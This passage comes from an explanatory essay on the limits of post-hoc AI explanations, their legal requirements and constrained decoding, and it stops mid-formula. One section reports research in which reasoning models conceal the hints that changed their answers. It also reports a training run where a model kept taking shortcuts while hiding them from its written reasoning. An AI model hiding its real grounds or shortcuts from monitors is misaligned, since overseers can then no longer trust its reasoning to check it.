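In the two-scorer example, the applicant knew that the bank's model was a table with four entries. People usually know much less. Günther and colleagues, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (revised November 2026), work out mathematically what a person can conclude from an explanation, given what that person already knows about the kind of model behind it.

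Their definition goes as follows. Let F be all the functions that the model might be, for example all decision trees. Once the applicant learns her score, she can discard every function that would have given her a different one. Call what remains F_predict. The explanation lets her discard every function that would have come with a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. Now choose n other cases at random and call them S. The explanation is informative if

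Pr( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0,

where "F on S" means all the patterns of outputs that the functions in F can produce on those cases. In other words, there must be some chance that a pattern that was possible before the explanation is impossible after it. If every pattern remains possible, the applicant has learned nothing certain about how the model would treat anyone else, or her own file after a change.

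The results cover four kinds of explanation: SHAP values, counterfactuals, gradients and anchors. A gradient shows how steeply the score rises or falls as each feature changes very slightly. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above £40,000 and no missed payments", together with its precision. Precision is the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
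|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual without a guarantee that it is the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |

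The failures all have a similar cause. For any pattern of outputs on the randomly chosen cases, a rich enough class of functions contains one that produces the pattern and still yields the required explanation, because the pattern and the explanation constrain the function at different inputs.

One can alter a function in a tiny region around the applicant's file to give it the desired gradient, or slope, there without changing the other cases. Limiting how quickly the slope can change prevents this, because the slope at one point then constrains the slope at nearby points. Limiting only the steepness does not, since a very small wiggle can reverse the slope while hardly changing the score.

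SHAP values can also be faked in this way, even though they draw on more of the model. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs for files that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. If features such as income vary continuously, randomly chosen people will almost certainly share none. A deep enough tree can therefore put each of these people in a separate tiny compartment and give them any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. This holds even for models that add up one deep tree per feature, where each SHAP value correctly measures what that feature contributes compared with its average.

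An anchor with a precision of 95% fails because the chosen cases can be among the 5% that the tree decides differently. A counterfactual gives the decision for one other file, but the decision may flip back for a slightly different one. An applicant who raises her income to £45,000 as advised has no guarantee of getting the decision the counterfactual gave if her savings have changed slightly in the meantime.

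A limit on the tree's depth removes this freedom. If the tree applies at most three questions to each file, it has at most eight compartments and so at most eight different scores. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant and then gives her a counterfactual, which describes a file that would be approved. Before she sees it, it is possible that seven other people were also refused and that all eight have different scores, which would make every compartment a refusal. The counterfactual rules this out because at least one compartment must be an approval, so she has learned something about other people from an explanation of her own case.

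Anchors with no exceptions and counterfactuals that are certain to be the nearest stay informative even for very complicated trees, because they come with guarantees about a whole region. If a counterfactual is the nearest, for example, every file closer to the applicant's must get the same decision as hers. Most search programs cannot guarantee that they have found the nearest one. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) surveys methods that use automated reasoning to give explanations with formal guarantees, and complains that popular methods can give the same "explanation" for an approved loan and a refused one. Early experiments raised doubts about whether formal methods were practical, but researchers have since found efficient ways to compute these explanations for decision trees and several other types of model.

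Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation of these kinds is uninformative, any finite number of them is too, so asking for more does not help.

Günther and colleagues use a strict standard, however, counting only conclusions that are certain and leaving probable ones to later work. A developer may have good reason to think that a model is fairly smooth without being able to prove it, and they accept that explanations can help with debugging. For example, a developer could act on the word "Posting" without a theorem. Explanations that meet the standard may still reveal little. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million compartments, and an explanation that rules out one pattern among so many counts as informative. The SHAP values in the two-scorer example also count as informative, because they narrowed the possible scorers until only one number was unknown, but they left the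 applicant's question open.

The theorem therefore leaves a role for explanations once limits are set. *The Limits of AI Explainability* shows that an explanation of a small region can be much simpler than the whole model and still be accurate there. But the recipient has to know how far the region extends, which LIME, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals do not provide. Somebody has to establish that extent separately, by restricting the model or by proving something about it.

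### How often the methods disagree

Running several explanation methods on the same decision is one way to learn how explanations behave on the models that people train. Worst-case theorems do not show that behavior.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words at the same rank.

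On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be identical rankings). But two gradient methods that rated single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, about what chance would produce. A likely reason for the close agreement is that LIME and Kernel SHAP both switched the same patches on and off.

Some disagreements are harmless because both explanations are right. If a score rises by a fixed amount w for each extra pound of income, the gradient for income is w for everyone. The SHAP value, by Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, is w times the applicant's income minus the average income. For an applicant who earns less than average, the gradient is positive because more income would raise her score, while the SHAP value is negative because her present income lowers her score relative to the average. A loan officer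 who saw only a plus sign from one method and a minus sign from the other could not tell that the two agree.

More recent work on credit finds partial agreement between explanation methods. *XALIGN* (2026) compares two versions of SHAP with LIME on German loan data. The methods show similar patterns for the length and size of the loan but sometimes disagree on the direction of a feature's effect. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model to predict default from 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The direction of an effect also varied between applicants. Income pushed the risk the same way for only 53 of the 100 they examined, so a general statement such as "higher income lowers your risk" would misdescribe about half of the decisions.

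Pratama and Tseng also found an omission that no comparison between methods would reveal. Previous defaults ranked sixteenth out of 17 features under SHAP, although they matter a great deal to lenders. The data include a loan grade, which a lender had already lowered for people with earlier defaults, so the defaults themselves added little to the model's predictions. A letter that gave the grade as the reason for refusing a loan would be faithful to the model, but the applicant would not learn that her old default had led to the refusal.

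Patel measured how much explanations change when only the data preparation changes. He trained a model on US census records to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Without changing the model, he then replaced each person's age in the input with the midpoint of an age band, as many companies do. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people he studied. But for 45% to 94% of them, the class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age changed by more than random variation could explain. The order of the features hardly changed. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when he reran it on the same record.

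Part of the change in the SHAP values correctly reflects a different calculation, because the model received a different age. The change is still a problem for anyone who wants to show applicants exact numbers. The statement "age was among the three most important factors" would usually have remained true after the change of bands, but "age added 0.12 to your score" often would not.

*XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. This is a reasonable first check, but methods that share an assumption, such as feature independence, can all give the same wrong explanation.

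### Reasons that language models write

Few loan officers want to read a list of signed decimals, so some developers now use a language model to turn the list into prose. Pratama and Tseng tested this on the loan application of a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 and asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. Their credit model estimated the risk of default at 94%. They gave a small language model the four most important factors with their signs and told it to use only those factors.

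The language model's paragraph was fluent but got three factors backwards. It listed the applicant's age, income and choice of a venture loan as raising the risk, although the SHAP and LIME results showed that all three had lowered it. It also omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the model relied on common beliefs about credit, such as that ventures are risky. They note that a program could have caught all the errors by comparing the named factors and their directions with the original list. This is one case with a very small model, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

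When a language model makes the decision itself, as the airline's agent does, there is no such list to compare with. Researchers instead change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. They have done this mainly with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Because that text can influence the answer, it is not strictly a post-hoc explanation. But people read it as an account of the decision, so it matters just as much whether it is faithful.

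Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the models gave reasons for the answer without mentioning the hint that had changed it.

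A different test found much lower rates of failure. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. If a model answers yes to both and gives plausible arguments each time, at least one of those arguments does not give its real grounds. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, contradicted itself in this way on 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04% when it reasoned before answering.

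So the same Claude model did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other. Contradictory pairs reveal only a bias strong enough to flip an answer, whereas a planted hint is easy for the model to use without mentioning it. Neither test covers long calculations that a model can do only by writing down the steps, where the decisive part would be harder to leave out. These results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and kind of input. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have long since replaced them.

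Training can unintentionally make a model's stated reasons less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but that did not mean it took fewer of them. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Penalising bad reasons can hide them from anyone who relies on the written reasoning to check a system, while leaving the behaviour in place.

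### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's explanations of its own decisions are unreliable, researchers can try to examine its computation directly by studying the numbers inside the network while it runs. This interpretability research could in principle reveal a shortcut that the explanations omit.

The models' own reports may have some connection to their internal activity. An October 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. Evidence that a model can sometimes do this doesn't guarantee that it did so in a given answer, and a person who has to judge one cancelled booking needs that guarantee.

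Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus away from explaining networks completely, which has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team will concentrate instead on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

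## What explanations let people do, and what the law requires

An explanation changes a decision only if someone acts on it. A doctor can use one to catch a wrong diagnosis before treating the patient. A rejected bank applicant can use one to challenge the refusal or work out what to change before reapplying. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use explanations to catch errors, but far fewer on how people use them to challenge decisions or reapply.

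### Catching a wrong output

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare people who see a model's advice with an explanation and people who see the advice alone. A comparison with people who have no AI also includes the effect of the advice itself. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions and made both comparisons. Explained advice improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no AI, but by only 0.09 over unexplained advice. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is about 11 percentage points, as it was in the lending experiment below, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations is about one percentage point.

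Even that estimate may be too high. The gain was only 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Feature lists did slightly better than counterfactuals (0.11 against −0.02), but this difference could also be due to chance.

An explanation may lead people to accept more good advice and also more bad advice, so a small average effect can hide two larger ones that cancel out. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured the two separately. In the study, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. For each application, they first decided alone, then saw a model's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, on a dashboard or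 in a chat.

| Group | Final accuracy | Agreed with the advice | Switched to the advice when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with set questions | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat with a language model | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

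The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the fall in the last column is too large for that, and it means that people with explanations gave up their own correct answers far more often. Those who chatted with the language model spent 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the advice-only group, and were no more accurate. They also understood less about which features influenced the model's advice than the other groups with explanations did. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

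In other recent experiments, explanations did less harm but gave people little help with the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people a prediction first and an explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, 33.67% of their answers were right both before and after they read the explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), neutrally worded explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them more accurate.

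*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study of nurses who plan shifts, suggests one reason. When the planners were given an explanation, they spent time looking at it and less time looking at the shift plan they were supposed to check. They accepted the AI's recommendations about as often either way. Reading the explanation seems to have replaced some of their checking.

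### Doctors and explanations

Some of the most favourable results come from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw output from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

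Part of this gain may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. The reasoning still helped after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. But the gain was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

The reasoning also did little to help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. With the ranked list, they followed its first suggestion in 80.0% of such cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. GPT-4, now an old model, was more accurate on its own than any of the radiologist groups, which makes it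 harder to rely on them to catch its errors.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit. The researchers asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and average accuracy rose from 79.9% with plain AI advice to 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The dermatologists were seeing the same images for the second time when they got the explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain. The explanations also came from a model the researchers had trained to recognise the features dermatologists look for, so this was not a clean test of post-hoc explanation.

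Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most of the studies that measured trust or understanding reported that explanations improved them. Only six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs:

- Two found that they helped, and both used explanations designed to make clinicians think twice.
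- Two found harm. In one of these, clinicians went along with 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified.
- One found mixed results and one found no effect.

The review also describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps that marked the important regions, so most of the gain came from the AI's predictions. In the only study that followed doctors in real time, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received AI predictions with heat maps.

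Explanations help some people with some tasks. Of the 13 studies of performance counted in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. The paper also mentions two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after reading its explanation of wrong advice, which is what a good check should achieve. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

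Expertise may account for some of these differences. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports on dermatology experiments in which explanations made lay people defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay readers of radiology reports made more accurate judgements when they had explanations.

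People can also use explanations to decide when to leave a task to the AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, and therefore better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

### The defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning. They argue that these explanations can still be useful, and they answer four criticisms.

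Critics say that explanations give a false sense of understanding, because a doctor who reads an approximation of a model only seems to understand the model itself. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgement, and people rely on them anyway. They care more about functional understanding, such as being able to predict how the output would change if the input changed, and they cite an experiment in which explanations improved this ability. Whether people can predict such changes is a good test of an explanation, but not every explanation passes it. In the example of the two credit scorers with identical SHAP values, the applicant could not predict what would happen if she lost her job.

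**An explanation alone does not justify a diagnosis.** A heat map shows which part of a scan influenced the model, but not why a doctor should believe the diagnosis. Hatherley and colleagues respond that doctors can combine the heat map with information about how the developers built and tested the system, and where it performs well or fails. This would help a doctor justify a decision, but much of the justification would come from the test results, which the doctor could have without the heat map.

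**Critics say explanations do not help people decide when to trust a model.** They point to a study in which empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. Defenders cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions, and in which experts followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones. Heat maps may suit this task well because a radiologist can judge the marked spot independently. The experiment shows that explanations can work as supporters hope, but Haag's average suggests that such large gains are unusual.

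**Explanations make people defer to machines.** Hatherley and colleagues concede this, but say that human explanations are often biased and encourage overconfidence too. They also propose remedies, such as making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. The lending experiment gives reason to doubt the second remedy, because everyone in it decided alone before seeing the advice, and those with explanations still abandoned most of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

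Hatherley and colleagues conclude that explanations are one useful tool among several, not a "silver bullet", and call for training, careful introduction of new systems and monitoring after release. Their argument strongly supports the view that post-hoc explanations have some value. It gives less support for relying on them to stop wrong outputs, because the benefits they cite depend on the task, the explanation's format and the reader.

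### Grounds for challenging a decision

A person who challenges a decision needs evidence that something went wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang, 2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. It distinguishes contestability from justification, which is about whether the decision was right, and from recourse, which is about getting a different result later. For example, an applicant may learn how to get a loan next year without learning that the bank was wrong to refuse her.

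Whether an explanation gives her grounds for a challenge depends on the kind of error:

| What went wrong | What a feature list can reveal | What a counterfactual can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has the wrong data about her | The error, if the list includes the values the bank used | The error, if the wrong value is one of those that change |
| The model uses race | Race, if it is an input and high enough on the list | Dependence on race, if race changes; nothing certain if it stays the same |
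| The model uses a stand-in for race, such as a postcode | The postcode, but not what it stands in for | The same |
| The model treats similar applicants differently | Little, without their files | Little, without their files |
| The bank broke one of its own rules | Little, unless she knows the rule | Little, unless she knows the rule |

Suppose the list contains "missed payments: 3" and she has never missed one. She can send the bank her statements and ask it to reconsider. If the list contains only "payment history", she can't see the mistake. A counterfactual showing that she needed another £5,000 of income would not reveal it either, even if she needed the extra income because of the three recorded missed payments.

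An applicant refused by a bank needs to compare her case with others to show unequal treatment, and an explanation of one decision does not let her do that. She needs the rule and the facts to show that the bank broke a rule. If the bank has promised never to refuse an applicant for a lack of credit history alone, she can challenge a refusal more easily with the text of that promise than with a list of SHAP values. A published limit can therefore give people grounds for a challenge that a feature list would not.

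Huang proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, which could help a great deal. In the example of the two scorers, the applicant would learn which scorer the bank used from a single query ("the same applicant without a job"). She could also change only her postcode and see whether the decision changed. But the bank would have to answer with the model it actually used, and the limit on queries would leave many other errors hidden.

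In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) argues that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable for identifying or overturning unfair decisions, so the law should allow fully automated decisions only from interpretable models. This is convincing when a challenge depends on how the model weighed the evidence, but less so when the bank has the wrong data, because an applicant can correct a false entry without knowing how much weight the model gave it.

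### Changing the facts and applying again

Recourse requires a more exact explanation than challenging wrong data does. The applicant may spend a year saving money on the advice in a letter, so the letter has to be right about what would change the decision. In an example from Hatherley and colleagues, a manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but his real reason is fear that the change would affect his own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change his mind.

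Counterfactuals suit recourse better than feature lists, but several things can still go wrong:

- She may be unable to make the change, for example if it is to be ten years older.
- The change may affect other entries in her file. A better-paid job raises her income but resets her years with the same employer.
- The bank may replace the model before she applies again.
- The change may improve her score without making her any more likely to repay, in which case the bank has a reason to close the loophole.

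People may also read more into an explanation than it contains. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses a fictional applicant, Alex, who was refused because of his credit score of 31. Its questionnaire asks readers what Alex could change to reach a score of 50, and whether the factor that mattered most for him matters most for everyone. It also asks whether the explanation contains enough information to answer.

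There is little evidence on whether people who follow such advice succeed. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study in which people in Japan imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and rated suggested changes. The study measured how willing they were to make each change, not whether the change would have helped them.

The bank could solve part of the problem by promising to approve the applicant if she makes the stated change within a year and nothing else in her file gets worse. The counterfactual would then be reliable because the bank had limited its own future decisions.

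### What the law makes a decision-maker disclose

European and US law require decision-makers to give people information about some automated decisions, whether or not the information improves those decisions.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A system makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with no real human involvement | On request, meaningful information about the logic involved and about the significance and expected consequences |
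| GDPR, Article 22 | The same decisions, where a contract or the person's explicit consent permits them | Review by a human, a chance to give her view and a right to contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, even if a human takes part | On request, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
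| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit or takes certain other adverse actions | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A lender takes such an action because of a credit report | The credit score used, the main factors that lowered it, the agency's name and the right to dispute errors |

Douglas notes that lawyers have long disagreed about what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice answered much of the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied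 to her data to reach the result.

The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand. The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that the agency might meet the duty by telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. If an agency objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

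A hard limit would not satisfy this duty. Suppose a bank with the 40% rule on repayments refuses an applicant because a model gives her a high risk of default, even though her repayments would be 25% of her income. Telling her about the rule would not explain how the bank used her data. Article 22 also guarantees her human review and a chance to contest the decision, and the rule would provide neither.

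Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when they believe a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Article 86 covers decisions in which a human takes part, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often do not. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

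It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for some of those systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same category of high-risk systems. A refused applicant therefore cannot safely count on it before December 2027.

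A hard limit would not be enough here either. The bank has to explain the system's role in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on, and a list of decisions the system could not have made would include neither.

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. The official commentary says that the reasons must be the ones the lender actually relied on, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

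The notice can still be very short. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how this counted against the applicant. The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system, such as finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Like a SHAP list, the resulting reasons do not show how much the applicant would have to change to get the loan.

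A general statement of the bank's limits would not meet this duty, because the applicant is entitled to the reasons for her own refusal. But if the 40% rule itself caused the refusal, the bank can give "repayments too high for your income" as the reason and be certain that it is true, without using a post-hoc method to estimate it. The applicant can also check the calculation herself.

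## Constrained decoding in language models

A bank can check the 40% rule with one division, because repayments and income are numbers in a file. A language model produces its decision as text, one fragment at a time. Constrained decoding applies a hard constraint while the model is writing. At each step, software works out which fragments could still lead to a permitted output and removes the others before choosing one.

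Developers mostly use constrained decoding to get output that other programs can read. The output is usually in JSON, which stores data in named fields, as in {"decision": "refuse"}. Developers usually specify its structure with a JSON Schema, a file that lists the fields and defines what each may contain. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) note in *JSONSchemaBench* that commercial providers such as OpenAI have built JSON Schema into their services.

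### How one step works

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The loop that Geng and colleagues describe goes like this:

1. The model reads the prompt and the text so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. A checker finds the tokens that can still lead to a permitted output. The resulting list is the mask.
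3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It draws one token according to the new probabilities, or takes the likeliest, and adds it to the text.

The loop repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the output.

Suppose a bank permits only the outputs "approve" and "refuse". The model gives "Based" a probability of 0.5 (it was about to write "Based on the file..."), "approve" 0.3, "refuse" 0.1 and everything else 0.1 in total. The mask leaves 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing both by 0.4 gives "approve" 0.75 and "refuse" 0.25. In symbols, the new probability of a token s is

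q(s) = p(s) / Z if the mask permits s, and 0 otherwise,

where p(s) is the model's own probability and Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens, here 0.4. Nothing inside the model changes.

For a simple format, such as a date or a fixed list of decisions, the checker can be a finite automaton, which is a set of states joined by arrows, with a character on each arrow. The automaton accepts a text if its characters lead from the starting state to a state marked as an end. But JSON fields can contain further fields, nested to any depth, and a finite automaton cannot keep track of any number of open brackets. Such formats need a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for building texts out of smaller parts, and a parser that keeps a stack of unfinished parts.

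### Tokens that do not fit the grammar

A grammar's basic symbols, such as a number, a field name or a colon, rarely match the model's tokens. One token may contain two symbols, such as a closing quotation mark and a colon, while a long field name may take four tokens.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) illustrates the problem with two symbols. Symbol B is an "a" followed by b's, and symbol C is an "a" followed by c's. The grammar requires B and C in turn. Suppose the model proposes the token "aba" at the start. Its first two letters complete a B, and its last letter begins a new symbol that could become either B or C. The grammar requires a C next, which is still possible, so the token stays in the mask. If the model then proposes "b", the second symbol can only be a B, so the checker removes that token.

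Checking which tokens in the whole vocabulary a grammar permits at every step is slow. Earlier tools took either more than a second per token or more than half an hour to prepare a grammar. Park and colleagues build a table beforehand that lists the sequences of symbols that could result from each token at each possible point within a symbol. Their tool prepared grammars about 18 times faster than comparable tools and needed 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. They also found that some existing tools removed tokens that the grammar permitted, and some never finished preparing even simple grammars.

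### Dead ends and finished outputs

It is not enough for the checker to confirm that the text is correct so far. Suppose the output must be three positive percentages that add up to 100, and the model has written 60 and then 50. Both are proper percentages, but no third number can complete the output. The checker has to remove "50" at the second step, before the model reaches the dead end. (Physical systems have the same problem, since a car can be undamaged and already unable to stop in time.)

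Given that condition, *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves the guarantee in two steps. First, the mask keeps only tokens after which some permitted completion exists, so the text can always still become a permitted output. Second, the mask includes the end token only when the text is already a permitted output, so if the loop ends with that token, the output is permitted. The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model, so it holds even for a badly trained model or one that a customer has tricked with a message.

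Constrained decoding doesn't guarantee that the model will finish its output. A model can keep adding words to a free-text field until it reaches a length limit, and the truncated text may not be a permitted output. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on school mathematics and found that 11.6% of one model's JSON outputs remained unreadable even with the mask, probably because of such a limit. This matches Schneider's result that monitors can enforce "never a bad output" but not "eventually an output". A bank can keep the constraint hard by discarding unfinished text and sending the case to a person.

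### A permitted output never becomes less likely

Nguyen and colleagues use the rescaling step to prove that masking cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer, as long as the specification permits that answer. Let y be an output made of the tokens s₁ to s_T. Without a mask, its probability p(y) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. With the mask, the software divides each of these by that step's total Z, so

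q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Z_T).

Each Z is the sum of some of the probabilities in a list that adds up to 1, so it is at most 1. Dividing p(y) by these numbers can't make it smaller. The probability of y rises if the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at any step, and otherwise stays the same.

If software always picks the most likely token and its unmasked output is permitted, the mask doesn't change the output. Each token in that output was already the most likely choice, and it still is after the mask removes some of the alternatives.

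The proof holds only if the model, the prompt and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask. It also fails if the specification is wrong. For example, if a schema requires a whole number and the right answer is 2.5, the mask rules out the right answer.

### Approve or refuse

Masking makes no permitted output less likely, but it raises the probability of some far more than others, so it can reverse the model's preferences among them. Suppose the model starts with "approve" 90% of the time and "refuse" 10%. It always stops after "refuse", but 99% of the time it follows "approve" with a condition, such as "if a guarantor signs". The bank's format has no room for conditions. Without masking, the model outputs "approve" alone only 0.9% of the time, less often than "refuse", but masking the conditions raises that to 90%.

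| Output | Model alone | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve with a condition | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Approve | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Refuse | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |

The values in the masking column follow from the loop. At the first step, the mask permits both words, so "approve" keeps its 90% probability. At the second step, the mask prevents the model from adding a condition, so the model has to stop.

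Exact conditioning keeps the model's probabilities for complete permitted outputs and rescales them once. Plain approval then gets a probability of 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%. This preserves the unconstrained model's ratio of about eleven refusals for every plain approval, whereas masking produces nine plain approvals for every refusal.

The mask goes wrong because it records only whether a token can lead to a permitted output, and not how likely that is. Alpay and Senturk show that exact conditioning requires a further factor:

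q*(s) is proportional to p(s) × h(s),

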